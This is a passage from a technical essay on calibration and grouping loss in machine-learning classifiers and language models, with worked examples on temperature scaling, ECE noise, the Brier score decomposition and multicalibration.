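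John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to finite two-player games where both sides may randomize. If a player has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, she also has one strategy that is good against all of them. So the forecaster doesn't need to know the rainmaker's strategy, because a single way of forecasting works whatever the rainmaker does. Hart's full version shows that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and 8,000 days for five.

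Hart reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report. The randomness can also be very small. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes a method that randomizes only between two nearly equal forecasts, which amounts to hiding the last digit.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. They imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Expertise shows in how a forecaster sorts the days, while calibration measures only whether the forecast for each group of days matches how often it rained. Foster and Hart still think calibration is worth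 having, and they give a simple way to improve a badly calibrated forecaster. Whenever she is about to announce 70%, her forecast is replaced with the share of rainy days among earlier days when she intended to say 70%. In the long run, this removes the part of her Brier score due to poor calibration, although the new forecasts need not be calibrated themselves. A second method, which randomizes, achieves the same improvement and also guarantees calibration.

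The forecaster in the theorem learns the outcome every day and can correct herself. A trained network can't do this on the corrupted pictures in ImageNet-C, because the researchers don't show it the labels. The theorem therefore can't explain why a Vision Transformer stays calibrated on them. Without knowledge of the events, calibration is harder to achieve under an unannounced shift than in weather forecasting. But the theorem does refute the general argument that a calibrated forecaster must know something about the events being forecast.

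### Errors that offset each other

A network can also become better calibrated on harder images because it was underconfident on easier ones. Suppose its accuracy on familiar photographs is 0.86 and its average confidence is 0.77. On shifted photographs, accuracy drops to 0.74 and average confidence to 0.75. The gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01 because accuracy happened to fall to about the level of confidence. The network's confidence barely responded to the shift, falling two points while accuracy fell twelve.

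Hekler and colleagues explain the falling ECE of their newer networks this way. The explanation fits their reliability diagrams, although not every network reached the point where its confidence matched its accuracy. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift, while others ended up close to calibrated or slightly overconfident.

The newer networks' confidence did follow their accuracy more closely under shift. It rose only a little relative to accuracy, while the older networks' confidence rose much further, taking them from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer networks also started out underconfident, which made their ECE after the shift look better still. ECE combines these two effects in one number because it uses the absolute size of each gap between confidence and accuracy. Reporting whether confidence was above or below accuracy, before and after the shift,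 would separate them.

Minderer and colleagues had already traced one case of this to label smoothing. Normally the training target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all the labels, which trains the network to be less confident. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in their study whose raw calibration could improve as corruption increased, and also the only one whose developers had used label smoothing.

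Versions of one EfficientNet were trained with different amounts of label smoothing and tested on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing always gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), and the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every severity. Smoothing had lowered confidence on all images, which helps when the images are hard enough to need it, so choosing an amount of smoothing effectively meant guessing how much the test data would shift.

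Offsetting errors can't explain the 2021 finding about model size in the same way. Temperature scaling on clean images removes most of a network's initial over- or underconfidence, and larger models' calibration advantage under distribution shift was clearest after that step.

### Rescaling confidence without reordering it

Temperature scaling itself shows how little calibration may have to do with resolution. With two labels, confidence depends only on the difference d between the two raw scores:

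$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

One picture has d = 2 and another has d = 1. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.88 and 0.73. At T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.62, and at T = 0.5 they are 0.98 and 0.88. The first picture has the higher confidence each time. Because changing T never changes the order, the AUROC stays the same even if the ECE falls from 15% to 1%.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a user will accept and reject the same cases as before if recalibration preserves the order of the confidences. Some recalibration methods make the order worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so all the cases in a bin are tied. With a single bin, it would turn any classifier into Model A, with an ECE of zero on the calibration images and an AUROC of 0.5.

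With more than two labels, changing the temperature can reorder cases by confidence. Suppose there are 100 labels. On one picture, the top label leads the second by 1 point, and the rest are too far behind to matter. On another, the top label leads each of the other 99 by 5 points. At T = 1, confidence is higher on the first picture (0.73 against 0.60), because the small probabilities of the 99 other labels on the second picture add up. At T = 0.5, those probabilities are close to zero, and confidence is higher on the second picture (more than 0.99 against 0.88).

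Studies differ on whether temperature scaling improves resolution in practice. Galil and colleagues found that it usually did, often by a lot, and mostly in networks whose fitted temperature was below 1, meaning they had been underconfident. Rabanser and Papernot found that it consistently lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 but barely changed selective performance, whereas averaging five separately trained networks improved selective performance considerably.

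In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and scored how well each one's confidence ordered its predictions, with 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. They also compared the usual way of choosing the temperature, which makes the correct labels as probable as possible, with one that optimizes the ordering directly.

| Network | Raw confidence | Temperature chosen the usual way | Temperature chosen for ordering |
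|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| VGG16 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

VGG16, an older network, had nothing to gain. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a much more accurate network, was remarkably bad at ranking its errors, and the usual temperature fixed only part of the problem. The best temperature for calibration is often not the best for ranking errors. An even simpler method, which uses the largest raw score after adjusting for the scores' overall size, brought EfficientNet-V2-XL down to 0.169.

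Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the main cause of poor ordering, but their results pointed to underconfidence. They suspect that label smoothing and similar training techniques are responsible. Smoothing can also lower a network's raw ECE on hard images. If they are right, a developer who judged networks by raw ECE under shift might pick one because smoothing had lowered its ECE, even though smoothing had also worsened its resolution.

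Adjusting overall confidence also doesn't correct calibration errors specific to certain kinds of input. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, note that a network can be calibrated on average over its validation set while being underconfident on inputs like its training data and overconfident on inputs far from it. A single temperature can't correct both, because it either raises confidence on all inputs or lowers it on all of them.

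### When the measurement itself depends on accuracy

ECE can change even when a model's calibration hasn't. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 100 pictures in one bin, each with confidence 0.5. By chance, the number of right answers will differ from 50 by about 4 on average, which ECE counts as a gap of 0.04. If the confidence is 0.9 instead, the number of right answers varies less, and the average gap is about 0.024. The more accurate model therefore appears better calibrated, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

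Using more bins makes this worse because each bin holds fewer pictures. Minderer and colleagues derived the size of the effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. For a bin with $n$ pictures and accuracy $\alpha$, the expected overestimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\delta) + \text{variance of confidence in the bin}\Bigr],$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in average confidence between the bin's right and wrong answers. The product $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is largest at an accuracy of 50% and shrinks towards 100%. There is also an error in the other direction, because too few bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin.

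The dependence on accuracy explains why the number of bins could reverse the relationship between accuracy and ECE among the BiT networks.

Noise could affect the comparison of model sizes. The main ImageNet tests divided 40,000 images into 100 bins of 400, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 0.02 in bins with 50% accuracy and 0.012 in bins with 90%. Those gaps are large enough to matter when the ECEs are 0.010 for a small ViT and 0.017 for a large one. But noise should inflate ECE less for the larger, more accurate model, which still had the higher ECE.

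Under shift, sampling noise can make larger networks look better calibrated, which is also the reported trend. Larger networks are more accurate, and as long as accuracy is above 50%, noise adds less to their measured calibration error. The noise is largest in the smallest test sets. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, so each of 100 bins holds 75, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show gaps of about 0.046 in bins with 50% accuracy. Noise matters less where the true gaps are large, because it raises and lowers the measured gap about equally often. It probably can't explain the whole advantage of larger models on severely corrupted images, where calibration errors were higher and the test sets bigger. But small differences in ECE on ImageNet-A deserve little weight.

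Minderer and colleagues address ECE's dependence on the choice of bins in two ways. First, they consider accuracy and ECE together. The set of networks that no other network beat on both measures rarely changed with the choice of bins, even when the ranking by ECE alone did. Second, they use two measures that need no bins: the Brier score and the likelihood, which is based on the probability the model assigned to the correct label. Both led to similar conclusions about the model families, even after the researchers subtracted what a network's accuracy alone would predict.

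That is a good reply for comparisons between families. The Brier score rewards resolution as well as calibration, so the agreement about which families are best also makes it unlikely that ViT and MLP-Mixer did well merely by imitating Model A. The reply helps less with size, because this agreement does not settle whether calibration improves or deteriorates from the smallest to the largest network within a family.

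### Do larger models rank their errors better?

The natural way to test resolution is to let the model decline to answer. In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the rest of the cases to someone else, such as a doctor. Each wrong answer and each abstention counts against the classifier.

Minderer and colleagues used this set-up to compare two BiT networks. The larger, R152x4, had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the smaller, R50x1, had an ECE 0.009 lower. The larger network performed better at every cost ratio they tried, for abstention rates up to about 70%. Comparisons within other model families gave similar results, both on ImageNet and on the paintings, toys and tattoos of ImageNet-R. The better calibrated network was preferable only in a few cases, at very high abstention rates.

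For a practitioner choosing between these networks, this result is nearly enough reason to take the more accurate one. It is harder to interpret as evidence about resolution, because the cost depends on how many errors a network makes as well as on how well it ranks them. Calibration has no direct effect at a fixed abstention rate, since only the order of the confidences decides which cases the network answers. Suppose a large network is right 85% of the time and has no resolution, while a small one is right 77% of the time, with 92% accuracy on the half it is more confident about and 62% on the rest. The large network makes fewer errors until the abstention rate reaches about 35%, and the small one makes fewer after that. The real R152x4 kept its lead to about 70%, so its ranking can't have been as poor as the large network's in this example. But an 8-point advantage in accuracy could still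 hide a moderate disadvantage in resolution.

Better evidence comes from studies that score the ordering separately. On ordinary ImageNet, Galil and colleagues found that larger models had better AUROC in some families and worse in others. In the Plex family, which its developers designed to give reliable uncertainty estimates, AUROC rose with size from 86.7% to 87.4% and then 87.7%. But 18 ViTs scored higher than the largest Plex model, including two with only 22 million and 36 million parameters. Rabanser and Papernot compared a simple convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, and found that the networks with greater capacity came closer to a perfect ordering. In tests that did not also vary capacity, they found that selective performance moved further from the ideal as corruption increased and when a cancer detector received tissue images from a different hospital.

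Cattelan and Silva come closest to an answer. After they repaired the confidence scores of their 84 networks, the more accurate networks were also better at ranking their errors below their correct answers. The same held on ImageNet-V2, and for six networks, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-Large, on ImageNet-C. Every network's ranking got worse under distribution shift, but by about as much as its drop in accuracy would suggest.

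The loss is substantial in practice. One ResNet-50 classified 80.8% of clean images correctly, but only 58.9% of images at the second level of corruption. To regain 80.8% accuracy by abstaining when its confidence was low, it could answer only 52% of the corrupted images using its raw confidence, or 59% after the repair. If its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 73%.

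Since larger networks are usually more accurate on shifted images, the pattern suggests that they also tend to rank their errors better there, at least after a repair. However, Cattelan and Silva did not set out to isolate the effect of size, and their six networks on ImageNet-C also differ in design and training. Before the repair, some highly accurate networks were among the worst at ranking their errors, and a user who takes the confidence directly from the network gets this unrepaired version.

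## How far can a calibrated credence be from the right probability for a single case?

Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to everyone in a group of patients. Since the model is calibrated, 60% of them have cancer. But half of the group may be certain to have it, while the other half have a true probability of 0.2. The average would still be (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, but the model's credence would be wrong by 0.4 for every patient.

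The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero here, because it only compares the credence of 0.6 with the observed frequency of 60%. Measuring the error for individual patients requires a score that depends on each patient's true conditional probability, Q(x).

### Splitting a score into three parts

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest average penalty does best by stating the true probability. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. If the chance of rain is 60%, a forecast of p costs 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p on average, which is lowest at p = 1, so it pays to exaggerate. The Brier score squares the difference, and this removes the temptation. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

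$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster can do nothing about q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p = q.

Now let S be a model's credence, C the actual frequency of the outcome among all the cases with that credence, and Y the outcome (1 or 0). The average Brier score has three parts:

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

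The proof starts from the formula above, which gives the score as Q(1 − Q) + (S − Q)². Writing S − Q as (S − C) + (C − Q) and squaring gives the two remaining terms, (S − C)² and (C − Q)², plus a cross term, 2(S − C)(C − Q). Among cases with the same credence, S − C is constant and C − Q averages zero because C is the average of Q, so the cross term also averages zero.

For the cancer patients, the parts come out as follows.

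| | Certain to have cancer | True probability 0.2 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Irreducible loss | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

If all the patients really had a probability of 0.6, the Brier score would also be 0.24, but all of it would be irreducible. Neither the Brier score nor the ECE distinguishes a model that gives every patient the right probability from one that is off by 0.4 each time.

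The arithmetic is the same as for the bent coin, but the variance is now across real patients who share a credence rather than across the possible biases of one coin. The model's output may not show that these patients differ.

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, traces the point to 1977, when Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler observed that a forecaster's calibration loss could be zero while some avoidable error remained. Meelis Kull and Peter Flach later named this remaining error "grouping loss". Tasche thinks "information gap loss" would also be appropriate, since the loss comes from information in the input that the model's credence does not reflect.

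Like aleatoric uncertainty, the irreducible part depends on what counts as the input. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits this part further to show how much of it richer data could remove. If a biopsy would settle whether each patient has cancer, adding biopsy results to the input could remove the whole 0.08.

Calibration limits grouping loss. Among cases with a calibrated credence of p, the variance of Q can't be more than p(1 − p), which it reaches when every Q is 0 or 1. The limit is 0.24 for a credence of 0.6 but only 0.0099 for a credence of 0.99. A single case with a credence of 0.99 could still have a true probability of 0, but at most 1% of such cases can, and at most 2% can have a true probability of one half or less. So a calibrated model's credences can be furthest from the true probabilities, on average, when they are in the middle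 of the range, where people tend to read them as an admission of ignorance.

Grouping loss equals the variance of Q across all cases minus the variance of C, which is one measure of resolution. AUROC doesn't measure how much better a model could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones with the same input.

### Why recalibration leaves the error in place

Recalibration can change 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7, but it gives everyone in the group the same number, and the right probability is 1 for some patients and 0.2 for the rest. The best single number is 0.6, which they already have. Any other number g adds a calibration loss of (g − 0.6)² and does not reduce the existing loss of 0.16.

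Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that perfect recalibration leaves grouping loss unchanged, as does any recalibration that keeps different credences different. A recalibration that merges credences whose actual frequencies differ increases grouping loss. Model B from the previous section was right on 95% of the pictures with confidence 0.95 and on 65% of those with confidence 0.65. Giving every picture 0.8 instead, as Model A does, keeps the model perfectly calibrated but adds 0.15² = 0.0225 of grouping loss, which raises the Brier score from 0.1375 to 0.16.

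Temperature scaling with many labels is a partial exception. It can change how pictures rank by confidence, so it may slightly raise or lower the grouping loss of the top answer.

The usual way to reduce grouping loss is to train a model that uses more of the input, but this can worsen calibration. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives an example with decision trees, which sort cases into groups by a series of questions and predict each group's average. A tree that puts everyone in one group has a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.15. In a more finely divided tree, the grouping loss falls to 0.12, but the calibration loss rises to 0.29 because each group's average rests on so few cases. *Random Forest Calibration* concludes that training has to balance the two losses.

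### Right answers with wrong credences

A model can be both calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet still have the wrong credences. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show this with a model that gives only credences of 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the cases at 0.7 have a true probability of 0.55 and half have 0.85, while half the cases at 0.2 have a true probability of 0.05 and half have 0.35. The average true probability in each group equals the credence, so the model is calibrated. The best guess is "yes" for every case at 0.7 and "no" for every case at 0.2, so no model could be more accurate, but every credence is wrong by 0.15.

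They also build a version that looks more like a neural network. The last step of a network computes a weighted sum of the features it finds in the input and converts the sum to a probability. Two inputs with the same sum get the same credence, however different they are otherwise. The true probability may also depend on a combination of features that does not affect the sum. The network stays calibrated if, among inputs given the same credence, the true probability averages out to that credence.

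How much this matters depends on how people use the credence. A doctor should treat a patient when the probability of cancer is above a threshold that depends on the harms of treating a healthy person and of missing a cancer. If the threshold is 0.15, all the patients in the opening example should be treated, and grouping loss leads to no wrong decisions. If it is 0.3, the patients with a true probability of 0.2 should not be treated, but a doctor who relies on the model's credence of 0.6 will treat them.

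Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, show that, in general, grouping loss harms decisions most when the calibrated credence is close to the decision threshold, because the individual probabilities then lie on both sides of it. They tested this with six pretrained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, where a platform has to weigh missed hate speech against wrongly flagged posts. Their estimate of how much grouping loss worsened decisions explained about half of the variation (r² ≈ 0.5) in how much decisions improved with further training, beyond the improvement from recalibration. Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC each explained a tenth or less. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than a simple one.

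### The same split for language models

The other common proper scoring rule is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Developers train language models to minimise it. In the log-loss version of the split, entropy replaces p(1 − p). The entropy of a prediction is its average log loss when its probabilities are right. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0.

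Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, state the result for a fully calibrated model, meaning one that is calibrated for all the possible next words together. If X is the text so far, Y the next word and q(X) the model's prediction,

$$\text{mean entropy of } q(X) = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q(X)).$$

H(Y|X) is the entropy for someone who knew the true probabilities. The last term is the information that the text contains about the next word beyond what the prediction already contains. For the cancer patients, the model's entropy is 0.97 bits. For someone who knew the true probabilities, the entropy would be 0 bits for half of the patients and 0.72 bits for the others, or 0.36 bits on average. The model's prediction therefore lacks 0.61 bits of information per patient.

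A model that ignores the text and always predicts the overall frequencies of words is calibrated but ignorant. If "the" makes up 5% of all words, the model gives it a 5% probability everywhere. "The" does come next 5% of the time, and every other word's probability matches its frequency in the same way. So the model is perfectly calibrated, although it gives "the" the same 5% after "sat on" as straight after another "the".

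Real language models are much better than this, but most of their avoidable loss is of the same kind. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 publicly available models, log loss on new text fell by less than 0.34%. For smaller models that they had trained to predict single characters, the improvement was less than 1% of the estimated avoidable loss. These tests measure only the miscalibration that the chosen recalibration method can fix, but on this evidence nearly all of these models' errors come from missed information.

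In the families of public models studied, a model with ten times as many parameters had roughly a third to a half less avoidable loss. If calibration loss is so small, nearly all of that improvement must have come from using more of the information in the text. This is good evidence that larger language models have credences closer to the true probabilities, at least on average and on ordinary text. But the evidence comes from the total loss. Calibration measures would hardly have shown the improvement, because recalibration had so little to fix in any of these models.

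### How to estimate grouping loss

Image classifiers are harder to assess, because nobody knows how much of their loss is avoidable. To calculate grouping loss directly, a researcher would need Q(x) for every picture, but each picture has only one label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues consider only the network's top answer, so Q is the probability that this answer is right. They estimate the average of Q over many similar pictures as the share of those pictures that the network gets right.

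1. Run the network on the test pictures. Record its confidence in each top answer and whether the answer was right. Divide the pictures into two halves with the same spread of confidences.
2. Sort the pictures into 15 bins by confidence.
3. In each bin, use the first half to grow a decision tree that separates right answers from wrong ones. The tree splits the pictures into regions according to their features in the network's last internal layer, just before it computes the label scores.
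4. Apply the tree to the second half and compute the hit rate in each region. The tree has not seen these pictures, so it gets no credit for patterns that arose by luck in the first half.
5. Take the squared difference between each region's hit rate and that of the whole bin, and average these over the pictures.

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.7 for the pictures in a bin and gets 70% of them right. The tree splits the bin into two equal regions with hit rates of 60% and 80%. Each rate is 0.1 from the bin's average, so the estimated grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The real grouping loss must be at least this high, since the probabilities may also vary within each region. For the cancer patients, a tree that separated them perfectly would give the full 0.16, one that separated them partially (into regions with 80% and 40% cancer) would give 0.04, and a random split would give zero.

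The estimate of grouping loss needs two corrections. The first is for chance, which makes hit rates differ between regions even when the true probabilities are all the same. With many regions of 30 pictures each and a true hit rate of 60%, chance alone would produce an apparent grouping loss of nearly 0.008, which is as large as some of the real estimates. The procedure subtracts the amount expected from chance. The second correction is for the width of the bins. Pictures with a confidence of 0.66 should be right more often than pictures with 0.61, and if both are in the same bin, this difference looks like grouping loss. The procedure fits a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and subtracts the variation that the curve predicts within each bin. For a calibrated network with 15 equally wide bins, this second correction is at most about 0.001.

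In simulations with known true probabilities, the corrected estimate came close to the real grouping loss when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends splitting the score into calibration and sharpness, partly because this is easier to estimate. The split is reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't show how much information a model has missed.

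### Results for image classifiers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet, and larger versions of most of them. They found little or no grouping loss on the ImageNet validation set, with no estimate above 0.003. They found substantial grouping loss in most networks on ImageNet-R, whose images include paintings, toys and tattoos. The table shows three of the network families.

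| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Calibration loss, raw | Grouping loss (at least), raw | Grouping loss (at least), recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ViT L-16 | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.4% | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-152 | 27.8% | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.018 |

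Recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from old confidence to new, brought the calibration loss of all six networks to 0.000. The curve was fitted on half of the ImageNet-R pictures themselves, which made the task much easier than temperature scaling on clean images. The grouping loss stayed about the same, as the theory predicts.

These are squared errors, so their square roots are easier to interpret. For ConvNeXt Large after recalibration, the square root of 0.060 is 0.24, so its confidence typically differed from the probability of being right by 24 percentage points or more, even though it was calibrated almost perfectly on these pictures. Splitting each bin of the recalibrated ConvNeXt Tiny into just two regions showed why, since the network was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other.

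The regions seemed to correspond to how realistic a picture was, or to the type of rendition. Networks were more accurate than their confidence implied on sketches, and less accurate on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos. Someone who knew only that a picture was a tattoo could therefore have improved on the network's calibrated confidence by lowering it.

Ranking models by raw calibration would also have been misleading. ConvNeXt Tiny and ViT B-16 are about equally accurate on ImageNet-R, and ConvNeXt has the lower calibration loss. But recalibration removes that loss from both models, and the detectable error that remains is nearly twice as large for ConvNeXt.

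Models also showed grouping loss on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and it was larger when every picture had the same corruption. ConvNeXt Large's estimated grouping loss was 0.030 with snow on all the pictures and 0.016 with a random mixture of 19 corruptions. The researchers suggest that errors from different corruptions partly cancel out in the mixture.

A test with text gave the same pattern. The language model BART judged whether statements such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics" were true of questions from Yahoo Answers. It had trained on five of the site's ten topics. On those five, it was right 88.2% of the time, and the test detected no grouping loss. On the five unseen topics, it was right 71.1% of the time, and its grouping loss was at least 0.015 both before and after recalibration.

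The loss shows up mainly under distribution shift, where the calibration of larger models has attracted much attention. Low calibration error on shifted data is therefore rather weak evidence that the credences are good for individual images.

### Does grouping loss fall with size?

The 2022 paper does not discuss network size, but its tables include a smaller and a larger version of 12 kinds of network. On ImageNet-R, the larger version has the higher estimated grouping loss in 11 of the 12 pairs, and the other pair is tied. With snow, the larger version's estimate is higher in nine pairs and lower in three. With mixed corruptions, it is higher in four, lower in seven and tied in one.

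I don't think the ImageNet-R figures show that larger networks are worse at giving individual pictures the right confidence, though they appear to suggest it. When a calibrated network is right less than half the time, as all of these are on ImageNet-R, higher accuracy raises the maximum possible grouping loss, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). That maximum is 0.16 for ResNet-18 and 0.20 for ResNet-152, which explains some of the difference between their grouping losses but not a doubling. Accuracy can't explain the difference between the Vision Transformers in this way, because the larger one was less accurate.

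A more important problem is that the decision tree uses the network's own features. If a larger network's features represent pictures in more detail, the tree can detect more of the grouping loss even if the total loss is no greater. The result would then mean that the larger network's last layer contains information about its likely mistakes that its confidence does not reflect.

These networks don't show the pattern that Minderer and colleagues found, in which larger models are better calibrated under shift. On ImageNet-R, the larger version also has a higher raw calibration loss in 11 of the 12 pairs. So the tables don't show what happens to grouping loss in families where larger models are better calibrated, but they do show that nobody should assume it falls.

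Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked several open models about 29,000 questions on people's birth years, the founders of companies and the composers of pieces of music. In the main tests, they measured a model's confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed with each other. Mistral-7B's calibration curve for birth years was close to the diagonal overall, but its calibration varied by nationality. It was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

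The table gives the estimated grouping loss for two sizes of LLaMA after recalibration. The figures are multiplied by 100 and are on a different scale from the image results (some of the paper's Brier scores are above 1).

| Questions | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Birth years | 0.76 | 4.02 |
| Founders | 0.74 | 1.31 |
| Composers | 8.83 | 1.48 |

The larger model is worse on two kinds of question and much better on the third. Results from only two sizes of one rather old model don't establish a trend.

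Recalibration cut LLaMA-7B's calibration loss on the composer questions from 25.56 to 0.16, but the estimated grouping loss rose from 4.67 to 8.83. Grouping loss can rise in theory because isotonic regression merges credences wherever accuracy fails to increase with confidence. Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups by the model's internal representation of each one, and recalibrated each group separately. This lowered the grouping loss to 0.93 and the Brier score from 33.94 to 27.06. The representation must therefore have contained information about the model's likely errors that its confidence did not. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue.

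### No guarantee for a single case

These estimates are all lower bounds, so a high estimate means the model has high grouping loss, but a model with a low estimate could have high grouping loss too. Perez-Lebel and colleagues would also like an upper bound, to identify models without grouping loss, but finding one is fundamentally difficult.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers methods that learn from cases with yes-or-no labels and then give an interval for the true probability of a new case. The interval must contain that probability at least 90% of the time, averaged over new cases, whatever process produced the data. Barber proves that if the same input practically never occurs twice, such intervals must be wide, and more data does not make them shrink towards zero. When the true probability is 0.5 in every case, the average length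 must be at least 0.9, as in an interval from 0.05 to 0.95, which is too wide to be of much use. The minimum is smaller for more extreme probabilities. It is 0.5 when the true probability is always 0.9, and 0.05 when it is always 0.99.

To see why, imagine two worlds. In one, a fair coin toss decides each picture's label, so Q is always 0.5. In the other, every possible picture has a fixed label, so Q is always 0 or 1, but the labels follow no pattern. If no picture turns up twice, the data from the two worlds look the same. A method that must work in both can't give a narrow interval around 0.5, because in the second world that interval would never contain the true probability. Barber shows that the interval must contain the label itself (0 or 1) at least 90% of the time.

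To narrow the interval, one must either make an assumption, for example that similar pictures have similar probabilities, or get several independent labels for the same picture. Multicalibration aims to give a guarantee for large subgroups, which is stronger than a guarantee on average but weaker than one for each single case.

The two worlds also show a limit on what an estimate of grouping loss can establish. A network that always outputs 0.5 has no grouping loss in the coin-tossing world and a grouping loss of 0.25, the highest possible, in the other. With one label per picture and no further assumptions, no upper bound on grouping loss could distinguish the two worlds.

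For photographs, the second world is often closer to the truth, because a person can usually tell the label from the picture. Model B is perfectly calibrated, so its whole Brier score of 0.1375 would then be grouping loss, with no irreducible loss. The same reasoning applies to the near-zero estimates on ordinary ImageNet, which mean that a decision tree could find hardly any pattern in the network's mistakes beyond what its confidence already expressed. The network was still wrong about many pictures that a person could have labelled correctly.

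## Are larger models calibrated within subgroups as well as overall?

No method can guarantee the right probability for each patient without further assumptions. A weaker requirement is calibration within each of many groups, such as patients over 70, women, and women over 70 with a family history of cancer. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) named this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about discrimination. A lender could give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The predictions would be calibrated for that community, but the lender would still turn away its creditworthy members.

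If larger models were multicalibrated, their good calibration would be better evidence of knowledge. Their confidence would match their accuracy on each of many kinds of picture, so overconfidence on one kind could not cancel underconfidence on another.

### The definition

Let f(x) be a model's prediction for case x, and let C be a collection of groups, which may overlap. The model is multicalibrated on C with tolerance α if, for every group S in C and every predicted value v,

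$$\Bigl|\, v - \text{average of } Q(x) \text{ over the cases in } S \text{ with } f(x) = v \,\Bigr| \le \alpha.$$

The full definition lets a model break this rule for a share α of each group, since some predicted values may be too rare to check. We don't observe the true conditional probability Q(x), but we can estimate its average over a large enough set of cases from the share with positive outcomes.

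If the only group in C is the whole population, this is marginal calibration. If C contains every possible group, down to groups of one, every prediction has to be within α of the truth. Multicalibration covers the range between these extremes. The model that gave all the cancer patients 0.6 fails badly if C includes the half who are certain to have cancer, because its prediction for them is off by 0.4.

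### Repairing a model one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated model.

1. Start with any predictions, such as 0.5 for everyone or the output of an existing network.
2. Sort the predictions into narrow bins. For each group and each bin, take the group's members in that bin and compare their average prediction with how often the outcome occurred.
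3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to all of those members' predictions, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until no sufficiently large set of cases breaks the rule.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.6 probability of having cancer, and 120 of them have it, so the model is calibrated. Of these patients, 100 are over 70, and 80 of those have cancer. The algorithm raises the older patients' predictions to 0.8. Only the younger patients are left at 0.6, and 40% of them have cancer, so the first repair has broken calibration for the population as a whole. The next repair lowers the younger patients' predictions to 0.4.

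| Stage | Prediction, over 70 | Prediction, 70 or under | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 | 48 |
| After the first update | 0.8 | 0.6 | 44 |
| After the second update | 0.8 | 0.4 | 40 |

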